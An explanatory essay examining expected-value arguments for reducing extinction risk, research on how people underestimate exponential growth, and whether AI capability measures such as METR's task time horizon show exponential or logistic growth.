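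If intuition can't guide us on very large numbers, the obvious alternative is to multiply. Suppose a measure lowers the risk of human extinction by one in a million. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, it saves 8,000 lives in expectation. If humanity's survival would also allow 10¹⁶ future people to live, the expected number of lives saved rises to about ten billion.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ assumes that a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years, each living 100 years. Including those people makes the measure more than a million times as valuable, so whether to count them matters far more than any plausible error in the estimate of 8,000.

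Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, build a general argument on this kind of calculation. Strong longtermism holds that, in today's most important decisions, effects on the far future, from about a century ahead, matter more than nearer ones. Greaves and MacAskill compare ways of reducing extinction risk with insecticide-treated bed nets, which prevent malaria and save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. The table shows how many lives they estimate $100 would save in expectation, under three assumptions about the number of future people.

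| Use of $100 | 10¹⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ future people | 10²⁴ future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preventing extinction-level pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Making artificial superintelligence safer | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

On the lowest assumption, which leaves out settlement of space and conscious digital beings, bed nets save more lives per dollar than asteroid detection and slightly more than pandemic prevention. Only the work on superintelligence does better than bed nets. The estimate for that work also has the least evidence behind it, and Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence exists. They assume a 0.1 per cent chance of an AI-driven catastrophe this century and suppose that $1 billion would prevent one in a hundred such catastrophes. If both the chance of catastrophe and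 the share prevented were 0.001 per cent, $100 would save only 0.001 lives, fewer than bed nets do. Greaves and MacAskill consider that combination unreasonable but admit that the point is contentious.

### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

If preventing extinction would save 10¹⁶ lives, a project with a one-in-a-trillion chance of preventing it would save 10,000 lives in expectation, and so would outrank a programme certain to save 8,000. This is awkward, because a far-fetched project could take priority over ordinary medicine as long as nobody could prove that its chance was zero. Philosophers call a decision theory fanatical if it requires people to give up any sure benefit for a tiny chance of a large enough one.

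Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail. They answer partly with a result by Beckstead and Thomas, which concerns a long series of gambles. The first gives a modest benefit for certain, and each later one is very slightly less likely to succeed but offers a far larger benefit. Someone who prefers every gamble to the one before it must, to be consistent, prefer the last, which offers an enormous benefit with almost no chance of getting it. To avoid that, they must at some step refuse the next gamble, however large its benefit, because it is very slightly less likely to succeed. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity, and show that it leads to implausibly extreme caution in other cases.

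The other answer is that the probabilities may not be so small. One in a million is roughly the risk of dying on a 35-mile bicycle ride or a 500-mile drive, and most people don't think it fanatical to wear a helmet or a seat belt. This argument supports government spending better than it supports private donations. On the estimate that $1 billion lowers the risk by one in 100,000, a gift of $10,000 lowers it by one in ten billion, and few everyday precautions address risks that small.

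Greaves and MacAskill add that intuitions about very low probabilities are unreliable, much as Broome argues for very large numbers. If both claims are right, people who multiply a huge number by a tiny probability can't rely on intuition to tell them when the result is wrong, so they depend entirely on the figures they started with.

### Thorstad's corrections

Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that those standard estimates are too high by many orders of magnitude. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that more happy lives are better and that expected value is the right guide.

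One mistake concerns how long a measure lowers the risk. Saving a millionth of 10¹⁶ lives requires humanity to escape the present danger and then survive another ten million centuries. If the risk of extinction in each century is *r*, the chance of surviving *N* centuries is (1 − *r*)ᴺ. For even a one-in-a-million chance of lasting ten million centuries, *r* would have to be at most about 1.4 in a million. Many longtermists put the risk in this century at 15 to 20 per cent. Thorstad argues that people today can probably do something about dangers in their own century, but little about those a million centuries away.

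Another mistake is to value a measure against one of these dangers while ignoring the others. With a constant risk *r* per century and *v* lives per century, the expected number of lives after the present century is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* if humanity survives this one. At a risk of 1 per cent per century, Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ future people falls to about 10¹¹. The table applies Thorstad's revised totals to the one-in-a-million measure. The last column shows the most the measure could cost and still save lives as cheaply as bed nets do, at $4,000 per life.

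| Lives counted | Expected number | Lives saved | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 8 billion | 8,000 | $32 million |
| Future people, 20% risk per century | 4 billion | 4,000 | $16 million |
| Future people, 1% risk per century | 100 billion | 100,000 | $400 million |
| Future people, 0.1% risk per century | 1 trillion | 1 million | $4 billion |
| Future people, Bostrom's full total | 10¹⁶ | 10 billion | $40 trillion |

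Thorstad makes the same corrections to a study of biological threats by Millett and Snyder-Beattie. In one of their models, prevention costs $18 to $50 per year of life saved. If the spending lowers the risk only in this century, and the total risk from all causes is 1 per cent per century, the cost rises to $1,800 to $5,000. If the total risk is 20 per cent per century, it rises to $35,000 to $100,000. The best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100.

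In this model, a more dangerous world makes preventing any one disaster worth less, because another will probably follow. People who want more spending on extinction risk often stress how dangerous the world is, which in this model weakens their case. They can avoid the problem by arguing that the risk will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. Thorstad calls this the Time of Perils Hypothesis and notes that others have given reasons to doubt it.

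The remaining mistake is to assume that humanity will fill whatever space it has. Birth rates have fallen below replacement in most rich countries. Thorstad cites a projection by Geruso and Spears that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if rates settle worldwide at 1.66 births per woman. The one-in-a-million measure would then save at most 30,000 people. But projections over many centuries are very uncertain, and Thorstad allows that digital populations might expand in ways human ones do not.

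Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, disputes that such corrections weaken the case much. One way to resist them is to average over different views of the future. Someone who thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the risk will soon drop to almost nothing should still expect at least 1 per cent of Bostrom's total, or 10¹⁴ people, and the measure would save 100 million of them. That chance would have to be below about one in a million for future people to count for less in total than those alive today. Thorstad's corrections therefore change the typical future more than they change the average. But an average that depends on one unlikely and very populous future brings back the problem of fanaticism.

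### What correct counting requires

A person who corrects for scope insensitivity must value a measure that saves 8,000 lives ten times as much as one that saves 800, when the lives and chances are equal and the money is public. Judged by what bed nets cost per life saved, the one-in-a-million measure would then be worth up to $32 million, even if future people counted for nothing.

Raising the value from 8,000 lives to ten billion takes further beliefs that are unrelated to counting correctly. One is that it is a loss if happy people never come to exist. On person-affecting views it is not a loss, because an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody, and people who never exist are not worse off. Greaves and MacAskill reply that most of their case for work on superintelligence still holds on these views, because a badly designed system could make life worse for a large population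 that will exist either way. They concede that their argument would fail if we discounted welfare even modestly just because it is in the future.

A person can also agree that an outcome would be best without having a duty to bring it about. Greaves and MacAskill argue that very high stakes outweigh most personal considerations, so people ought to choose something close to the best option. Mogensen rejects that principle in *Staking Our Future*. Others object to adding up small benefits across many people, and a one-in-a-million cut in risk gives each person only a very small benefit. Greaves and MacAskill answer that refusing to add up small benefits would remove the duty to vote or to fight in a just war. Heikkinen argues that they have not shown views that refuse to do so to be clearly mistaken.

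Counting equal lives equally doesn't imply the Repugnant Conclusion either. It settles how many people to rescue, but not whether a larger number of worse lives can make up for the loss of better ones. Two officials who both multiply correctly could therefore value the same measure differently, one at $32 million and the other at $40 trillion, without either being insensitive to scope.

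## How people misjudge exponential growth

Problems about exponential growth have correct answers (nine doublings of 1 make 512), whereas philosophers disagree about how much concern should grow with numbers. In the 1970s, psychologists began to measure how far people's estimates fall below the correct answers, and economists have since looked for effects of these errors on household borrowing and saving.

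### Extrapolating from past numbers

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published an experiment on how people perceive growth. Participants saw a pollution index for five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and intuitively estimated its value five years later. The index grows about 2.7-fold a year, so it should reach about 22,000. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90 per cent of the participants guessed less than half the correct value, and two-thirds guessed less than a tenth of it.

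Wagenaar and Sagaria found that a simple formula described the answers well. If a series really multiplies by e^*b* each year, where e is about 2.718, people continue it as if it multiplied by

*c* × e^(β*b*)

Here β is the share of the growth exponent that people take into account, and *c* is their general readiness to name large numbers. Both equal 1 for someone who extrapolates correctly. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) gives the 1975 values of β as about 0.20 for most people who saw numbers and 0.04 for most who saw graphs. If *c* is 1, someone with a β of 0.20 treats 2.7-fold yearly growth as 22 per cent growth and expects the index to climb from 148 to only about 400. A straight line through the last two readings would reach 613, so the estimate is too low even for linear growth at the latest pace.

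*On getting it right by being wrong* (Hamann, 2022) calls the 1975 study seriously flawed and criticises researchers for citing it for decades without checking it, so the study's exact percentages deserve some caution. But later experiments with other designs also found the error, and *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers and colleagues, 2020) found it in guesses about Covid-19 cases.

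Five numbers also do not determine a single rule, because many curves pass through the same five points. Some of these curves are polynomials, which are sums of powers such as squares and cubes and eventually fall far behind an exponential. Jones proposed in 1977 that people fit the simplest polynomial that matches the data. If so, they should do better with more data, because a curve through more points includes higher powers and climbs faster.

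Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, tested this on 128 psychology students in Leiden. All the students saw growth over the same period and range, but some saw three numbers (3, 20, 148), some five and some seven (3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148). They had 20 seconds to predict the value the series would reach if it continued for as long again. The table compares the simplest polynomial's predictions with the students' typical answers, calculated from equations that Wagenaar and Timmers fitted to their responses. The correct answer is about 8,100 in every row.

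| Numbers shown | Simplest polynomial | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 737 | about 780 |
| 5 | 2,625 | about 440 |
| 7 | 4,035 | about 320 |

Students estimated exponential growth less accurately when they saw more data. Among those who were told that the series covered five years, students who saw three numbers gave answers about three times as high as those who saw seven. Wagenaar and Timmers suspected that people judge growth from the first few differences between neighbouring numbers. The first difference was 17 in the three-number series and only 2 in the seven-number series.

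The fitted β was close to zero in all three cases, which means that students multiplied the last number by roughly the same factor however fast the series had grown. Those who saw three numbers used a bigger factor than those who saw more, but they were no more sensitive to the rate of growth. An official who receives monthly figures may therefore get a weaker impression of growth than one who receives the same figures once a year.

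The result does not seem to depend on showing the growth as numbers. In *The pond-and-duckweed problem* (1979), Wagenaar and Timmers presented it as duckweed spreading over a pond, and people again extrapolated less when they had more observations.

### Series that fall

People judge exponential change much better when the quantity is falling. Population growth, for example, can also be described as a fall in the land available per person. Timmers and Wagenaar gave 35 students in Utrecht falling series such as 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, which should reach 3 after another five years. Among the students who predicted a value, the best quarter came close to the correct answers, and the median β was between 0.54 and 0.65, compared with 0.20 for rising series. Other students predicted *when* a series would reach a given level, and did better still. The correct year was always 1980, and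 even the weaker students typically said 1980 or 1982.

Straight-line extrapolation doesn't explain this result, because continuing the last drop, from 1,097 to 403, would put the index below zero a year later. Timmers and Wagenaar suggest that people estimate the growth rate from the differences they see, and that large differences make the estimate more accurate. A falling series has its largest differences at the start, where people can see them, while most of the change in a rising series is still to come.

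A second experiment used 72 graphs, each showing one rising and one falling curve that would reach the edge of the picture at the same point. One curve changed fastest at first and then levelled off, while the other started slowly and sped up. In 67 per cent of their answers, the 27 participants picked the curve with the fast start as the one that would get there sooner. That curve was rising in half of the graphs and falling in the other half, which made almost no difference to the answers. The preference was strong for steep curves and absent for the gentlest ones.

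### Two formulas for the bias

Economists needed a measure of the bias that they could apply to loans and savings, where people usually know the interest rate and don't have to infer it. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and grows at a rate *i* per period for *t* periods. The correct result is (1 + *i*)^*t*. Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman assume that people shrink the exponent:

perceived result = (1 + *i*)^((1 − θ)*t*)

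A person with θ = 0 is correct. This is Wagenaar and Sagaria's formula without *c*, since 1 − θ does the same job as β. Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff instead assume that people apply compound growth to part of the rate and simple addition to the rest:

perceived result = (1 + α*i*)^*t* + (1 − α)*it*

With α = 1 this gives the correct value, and with α = 0 it gives a straight line.

For the planner's nine doublings, *i* is 1 and *t* is 9. If θ is 0.5, the exponent shrinks from 9 to 4.5 and the planner expects 2^4.5, or about 23. If α is 0.5, the planner expects 1.5^9 + 0.5 × 9 = 38.4 + 4.5, or about 43. The table shows how the judgements diverge as the doublings continue.

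| Doublings | Correct | α = 0.5 | θ = 0.5 | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 4.9 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 6 | 64 | 14 | 8 | 7 |
| 9 | 512 | 43 | 23 | 10 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 136 | 64 | 13 |

Levy and Tasoff's formula gets the first period right. This seems realistic, because anyone told that a sum of 1 doubles every year knows it will be 2 after one year. With θ = 0.5, Stango and Zinman's formula gives 1.4 and stays below the straight line for the first few periods. At θ = 1 it predicts no growth. But θ has a simple meaning in their formula. A person with θ = 0.5 treats the doubling time as twice its real length, and so expects the ninth doubling after eighteen years.

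Both formulas can describe someone whose estimates curve upwards but fall far below the truth. Calling such a person's thinking "linear" is only roughly accurate, because they know that growth accelerates but underestimate by how much.

### Faster growth and longer horizons

In *Unaware or Unaccepting*, a doctoral dissertation that also deals with beliefs about AI, Meikle (2018) tested how the error changes with the growth rate and the length of time. He told 455 Americans that a bank would give them $1 and pay a fixed return at the end of each year. Each person saw one of six rates and the first three balances, then guessed the balance after 20 and 40 years without a calculator or scratch paper. The table shows the correct balances, calculated from the rates, and the share of people who guessed too low.

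| Yearly return | Correct after 20 years | Guessed too low | Correct after 40 years | Guessed too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6.73 | 61.0% | $45.26 | 79.2% |
| 25% | $86.74 | 79.5% | $7,523 | 87.7% |
| 50% | $3,325 | 97.6% | $11.1 million | 100% |
| 100% | $1.05 million | 92.3% | $1.10 trillion | 94.9% |
| 250% | $76 billion | 98.6% | $5.8 sextillion | 98.6% |
| 500% | $3.7 quadrillion | 98.6% | $13 nonillion | 94.5% |

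At a growth rate of 10 per cent over 20 years, most people guessed too low, but the result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.053). So the bias is hard to detect when growth is modest and the period fairly short. At rates of 50 per cent and above, nearly everyone guessed too low, so the share who did so could not rise much further.

Meikle's main measure was the error in dollars, which is a poor guide to accuracy here. A guess of half the correct balance is off by $3 at a 10 per cent return and by more than $1,600 at 50 per cent, although the proportional error is the same.

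However, the errors also grew relative to the correct balance. At 10 per cent over 20 years, the median error was $3.73, exactly the error of someone who adds ten cents to $1 twenty times and answers $3, which is 45 per cent of the correct balance. At 10 per cent over 40 years, the median error matches an answer of $12, or 27 per cent of the correct balance. At 50 per cent over 40 years, it matches an answer of about $135, when the correct balance is over $11 million.

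No single θ fits these answers, because it would have to be about 0.4 for the person who says $3 and 0.7 for the one who says $135. Levy and Tasoff's α also varies. It is 0 for the answer of $3 and about 0.6 for the answer of $12. A parameter estimated from a ten-year loan may therefore understate the error in judgements about faster or longer growth.

Participants received 20 cents regardless of accuracy, which probably made their answers less careful. But experiments that reward accuracy also find large errors.

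### Training, experience and confidence

Even people with an advanced mathematical education can misjudge exponential growth, as Berg, Lungu and colleagues (2022) note in *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*. They cite Christandl and Fetchenhauer (2009), who found that both laypeople and experts misperceive the effects of economic growth. An economy that grows by 2 per cent a year is about seven times as large after a century, while adding 2 per cent of its original size each year would make it three times as large.

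Other results are more favourable to training. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. Participants extended linear trends accurately but placed noisy exponential ones too low, and those who knew more mathematics made smaller errors. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, mathematical education made no difference at first, but better-educated participants learned more from a short lesson on exponential growth.

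These findings are compatible if education mainly gives people a method they use only when prompted. A person can know the formula for compound interest and still answer from a general impression when asked for one.

Everyday experience may help as well. In a study published in 1983, Keren compared Canadians with Israelis, who were living with very high inflation. The Israelis underestimated exponential growth, but less than the Canadians did. The two countries differ in many ways besides inflation, so the comparison can't show that rising prices taught the Israelis anything. Jones also disputed what they had learned, arguing in 1984 that people perceive inflation as a polynomial. If so, a person could expect much higher prices without understanding that prices multiply.

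The error would do less harm if people knew they were making it, since they could look up the answer or ask for help, but many don't know. In a 2017 experiment, Levy and Tasoff found that people overestimated how well they could answer questions about exponential growth and were too confident that they could solve them with a spreadsheet. Cordes, Foltice and Langer found that participants strongly overestimated the accuracy of their intuitive judgements, even though they were paid for good answers.

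Cordes, Foltice and Langer distinguish arithmetic errors from conceptual ones. A calculator removes only the arithmetic errors, because a person who misunderstands the problem doesn't know what to enter. On average, their participants were willing to pay too much for help with the arithmetic. This is odd for overconfident people, but it makes sense if they blamed their errors on the arithmetic and didn't notice that they had misunderstood the problem.

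Schonger and Sele found in 2020 that people underestimated exponential growth even though, when asked directly, they knew about this tendency. A planner can agree that people make this mistake and still feel sure of the particular number in the plan.

### Borrowing and saving

People also misjudge exponential growth in household finance, where compound interest increases both debts and savings. An unpaid debt of $1,000 at 20 per cent a year grows to about $6,200 in ten years, but someone who assumes the interest is always $200 a year expects to owe $3,000. A saver who deposits $1,000 at the end of each year at 5 per cent has about $121,000 after 40 years, compared with $79,000 if the interest earned no interest. McKenzie and Liersch (2011) found in *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* that most participants expected savings to grow in a straight line over 40 years, and so grossly underestimated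 what they would have at retirement.

Levy and Tasoff work out that, under fairly general conditions, someone who underestimates exponential growth will spend too much now, because saving seems to bring less than it does. Such people also keep revising their plans, because their debts or savings grow faster than they expected. Borrowers then cut their spending, while savers raise theirs. Simple impatience would not produce these surprises, so researchers can in principle tell it apart from misjudged growth.

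Stango and Zinman looked for the effects in a 1983 survey of American households. The survey asked people to imagine buying $1,000 worth of furniture and repaying the dealer in twelve monthly instalments, then to state how much they would expect to repay in total and what interest rate this implied. Stango and Zinman measured bias as the gap between the stated rate and the true one. In *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009), they report that more biased households borrowed more and saved less, after allowing for many other differences between them.

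The furniture question is an imperfect measure of exponential growth bias. Someone who expects to repay $1,200 in instalments over a year on a $1,000 loan may say that the rate is 20 per cent, when it is about 35 per cent. The rate is higher because the borrower owes less after each instalment, so the average debt over the year is only a little over half of the $1,000. Even simple interest on that shrinking debt comes to about 37 per cent, so compounding does not cause the gap. A person who understands doubling could therefore do badly on the question because they forgot about the repayments. Stango and Zinman derive the underestimation of loan rates and of exponential growth from the same formula, but the survey can't confirm that the two mistakes have the same cause.

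Levy and Tasoff measured the bias more directly, by asking people about growing assets and paying them for accurate answers. They classed about a third of a representative American sample as fully biased (α = 0). People with a stronger bias had accumulated fewer assets. This is again a correlation, and the causation could run the other way, since people who own investments have regular chances to learn about compound growth.

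The estimated size of the bias also depends on the method. Some researchers infer it from people's choices between sums of money at different dates. Their estimate is about half as large if they account for an extra dollar being worth less to someone who already has many.

### When a straight line is a sensible guess

Few real processes keep growing exponentially. An epidemic slows as fewer people are left to infect, and sales of a new product slow once most buyers own one. Harvey and Reimers argued in 2013 that forecasters who expect a trend to weaken may be responding sensibly to the world they know. On this view, participants in the pollution experiments expected the trend to flatten because they had seen many others do so.

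Whether a straight-line forecast is more accurate than an exponential one depends on how close the ceiling is. After nine periods, the planner's straight-line forecast is 10 and the exponential forecast is 512. Measured as ratios, the two are equally wrong if the true value is about 72. With a ceiling of 100, logistic growth has passed 72 by then, so the exponential forecast is closer. If the ceiling were 50, the quantity would have reached only 46, and the straight-line forecast would be closer. Someone who has no idea where the ceiling lies could reasonably choose a figure between the two forecasts.

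The defence applies best to experiments in which people had to infer the rule from a few numbers, but even there it is incomplete. Wagenaar and Timmers asked for the value if "the process goes on uninhibited", which rules out a ceiling, although some students may not have taken the condition seriously. Expecting a slowdown also does not explain why people predicted a third as much growth after seeing seven readings as after seeing three, because both series describe the same process over the same period. The defence would apply as much to a falling series as to a rising one, yet people took far more account of the growth rate when the series fell.

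Doubt that a trend will continue cannot explain the errors in experiments where people knew the rate and the rule. Meikle's bank promised a fixed return every year and listed the first three balances, so people had no reason to doubt that the growth would continue. A saver who answers $3 when the balance will be $6.73 has made an arithmetic error. The same is true of most of McKenzie and Liersch's participants, and of anyone who applies straight-line arithmetic to a loan with a fixed rate.

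People who underestimate exponential growth may be applying a good habit from uncertain forecasts to problems where it doesn't belong, but a borrower who makes this mistake still owes the full amount. When an official forecasts slow progress in a new technology, asking where they think the ceiling is, and what the figure would be without one, would help to tell a considered judgement from a miscalculation.

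## Whether AI progress is exponential

An official who expects AI to improve by the same amount every year will underestimate its progress only if the yearly improvements are getting larger. Whether they are depends on the measure, because progress across the same AI models can be exponential on one scale and linear on another.

### METR's task time horizon

Claims that AI progress is exponential often rest on the task time horizon. This is the length of task that an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled person needs for the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, proposed the measure and uses a success rate of 50 per cent. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them. The AI usually finishes several times faster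 than a person would.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group times the tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do each task as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours average to two hours. Where reliable times are missing, METR mostly relies on experts' estimates. The AI model attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

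probability of success = σ(β × (ln *h* − ln *t*))

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's horizon, and β sets how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(*x*) = eˣ / (1 + eˣ) turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is one half. If β is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon succeeds 80 per cent of the time on half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of the time on eight-hour tasks.

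*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum thread that quotes METR's results, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 25 minutes at 80 per cent. The 50 per cent rate partly reflects a mixture of tasks GPT-5 can do and tasks it cannot. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

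Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks, found much shorter doubling times for recent years. The last column of the table shows the growth over a year that each doubling time implies.

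| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

A line fitted from 2019 averages the slower early years with the faster recent ones. A line fitted from 2024 shows the recent pace better but uses fewer models, so each new result can shift it a lot. A LessWrong post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, uses the same update to estimate tenfold growth a year, or a doubling every 110 days. In March 2026, after publishing the 89-day figure, METR corrected a statistical mistake in its estimates. There is better evidence for some acceleration than for any particular doubling time. If the doubling time has fallen, growth since 2019 has been faster than a single exponential.

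Multiplying the time a task takes a human by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes. Raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold rises. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, so most of that rise fell in the range where difficulty hardly changes.

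### A straight line on another scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability, into one score per model. The best score has risen by roughly 15 points a year since 2024, close to a straight line. This linear rise is largely consistent with METR's exponential. Naam points out in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, among models METR has tested, an increase of about five points on the index goes with one doubling of the 80 per cent horizon. Fifteen points a year would then mean three doublings a year, or one every four months.

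A forecaster who adds 15 points a year to the index therefore makes about the same prediction as one who multiplies the horizon by eight. Extrapolating in a straight line is a mistake only when the forecaster does it with the horizon measured in hours.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing scale can show whether AI itself is improving exponentially. One degree Celsius is the same size anywhere on the thermometer, but AI ability has no such unit. Lewis says benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. If he is right, "exponential" can describe growth in hours of human work or in dollars, but not growth in ability itself. The horizon still has the advantage that its unit, hours of human work, means something outside the test.

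Tests marked from 0 to 100 per cent are a poor guide to long-run growth because the scores must level off. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, reports that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5 to 25 per cent in 2025. The score cannot rise fivefold again, because that would take it to 125 per cent.

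Suppose a model answers 5 per cent of a test's questions correctly, which is odds of 1 to 19, and those odds double every year. Its yearly scores would be 5, 10, 17, 30, 46, 63, 77, 87 and 93 per cent. Progress would seem to speed up and then slow down, although the odds grow exponentially throughout. A flattening score may only mean that the test has run out of hard questions. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how researchers keep replacing exhausted tests with harder ones whose scores aren't comparable, so no trend line covers a long period. METR avoided the problem by measuring tasks by how long they take people, which puts tasks of a few seconds and tasks of several hours on one scale with no upper limit.

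### The case for a logistic curve

A measure without an upper limit can still level off if the technology does. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that METR's data support such a levelling off about as well as they support exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow, fell on 6 June 2025, before the last few models came out.

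The logistic curve fit the data much more closely, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340 for METR's exponential. However, the comparison favours the logistic curve, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that it is unfair. They fitted the logistic to the horizons themselves, while METR fitted its line to their logarithms. A forecast of 140 minutes for a true horizon of 120 has a squared error of 400, while a forecast of 4 minutes for a true horizon of 2 has a squared error of only 4, even though it is double the true value. Most of the exponential's error therefore comes from the few longest horizons. The logistic curve also has an extra parameter, and Ge and colleagues tested both curves on the data they had used to fit the logistic.

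Ge and colleagues also explain why growth might look exponential and then stop. They treat a model's horizon as the product of its basic ability and its reasoning, each of which follows its own logistic curve. Reasoning here means the skill of working through a problem in steps, which developers began to train explicitly with o1. They prove that a product of several such curves, spaced out in time, keeps growing quickly until the last one flattens. In their fit, basic ability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was due to pass its own in June 2026. Without another breakthrough, the overall horizon would then level off.

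Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible and say they want to show how fragile forecasts of it are. Their account of successive techniques is the more persuasive part of the paper, since it explains past growth without assuming that growth must continue. But the forecast then depends on whether another technique arrives, which cannot be predicted from the curve.

### What later models did

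The single logistic curve can be checked against later models, because its inflection point comes at half its ceiling. In METR's original results, as tdo lists them, the horizon was 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, released that August. If the inflection point came between these two models, the ceiling is between 3 and 4.6 hours. GPT-5's horizon was longer on METR's larger set of tasks, at 3 hours 34 minutes, which would raise the upper bound on the ceiling to about seven hours.

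In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so this result alone doesn't quite rule out a seven-hour ceiling. METR then put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Naam reports an 80 per cent horizon of four hours for Mythos Preview, which is about as long as the ceiling that the original results implied for the 50 per cent horizon. The curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data up to November 2025 is almost certainly wrong about where growth would stop.

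Their two-part model is harder to test because its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026, so only later results can distinguish the two. METR published such results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, says that METR added much longer tasks and found some abilities still improving exponentially. This is evidence against a plateau in the summer of 2026, although a few months is a short time to detect one.

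METR objects to logistic fits mainly because it has seen no slowdown. It adds that small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings when the data cover only the early part of the curve. The second point weakens the forecast by Ge and colleagues, but it also means that METR's data cannot rule out a ceiling further up.

### Why a ceiling is hard to see

A logistic curve can be written in terms of the exponential it resembles at first. If *E* is the exponential value and *K* is the ceiling, the logistic value is

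*E* / (1 + *E*/*K*)

The logistic value is only 9 per cent below the exponential when *E* is a tenth of *K*, and 50 per cent below when *E* equals *K*. The table shows a horizon that would start at one hour and double every four months if nothing limited it.

| Months elapsed | Exponential | Ceiling of 40 hours | Ceiling of 400 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 8 hours | 6.7 | 7.8 |
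| 16 | 16 hours | 11.4 | 15.4 |
| 20 | 32 hours | 17.8 | 29.6 |
| 24 | 64 hours | 24.6 | 55.2 |
| 36 | 512 hours | 37.1 | 225 |

After 16 months, the exponential is 1.4 times as high as the curve with a 40-hour ceiling. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a time horizon of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, with an interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours, so a single estimate can be off by a factor of about two in either direction. An analyst could not tell from one such estimate which curve progress is following. Averaging over many models reduces the error in the trend, but only the most recent models provide much evidence about a ceiling.

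METR's measurements are also least reliable for those models. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it completes to locate the 50 per cent point, and by early 2026 the best models were completing most of the hardest tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the later set take 16 hours or more, by Metavert's count, and Cotra notes that METR had to guess how long people would take more often for long tasks. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set. The longer tasks in the November update are meant to cover this range.

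Errors in estimates of how long tasks take people affect METR's time horizons more than the trend in those horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for failed human attempts and for uncertainty about how long people take. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the doubling time stays the same.

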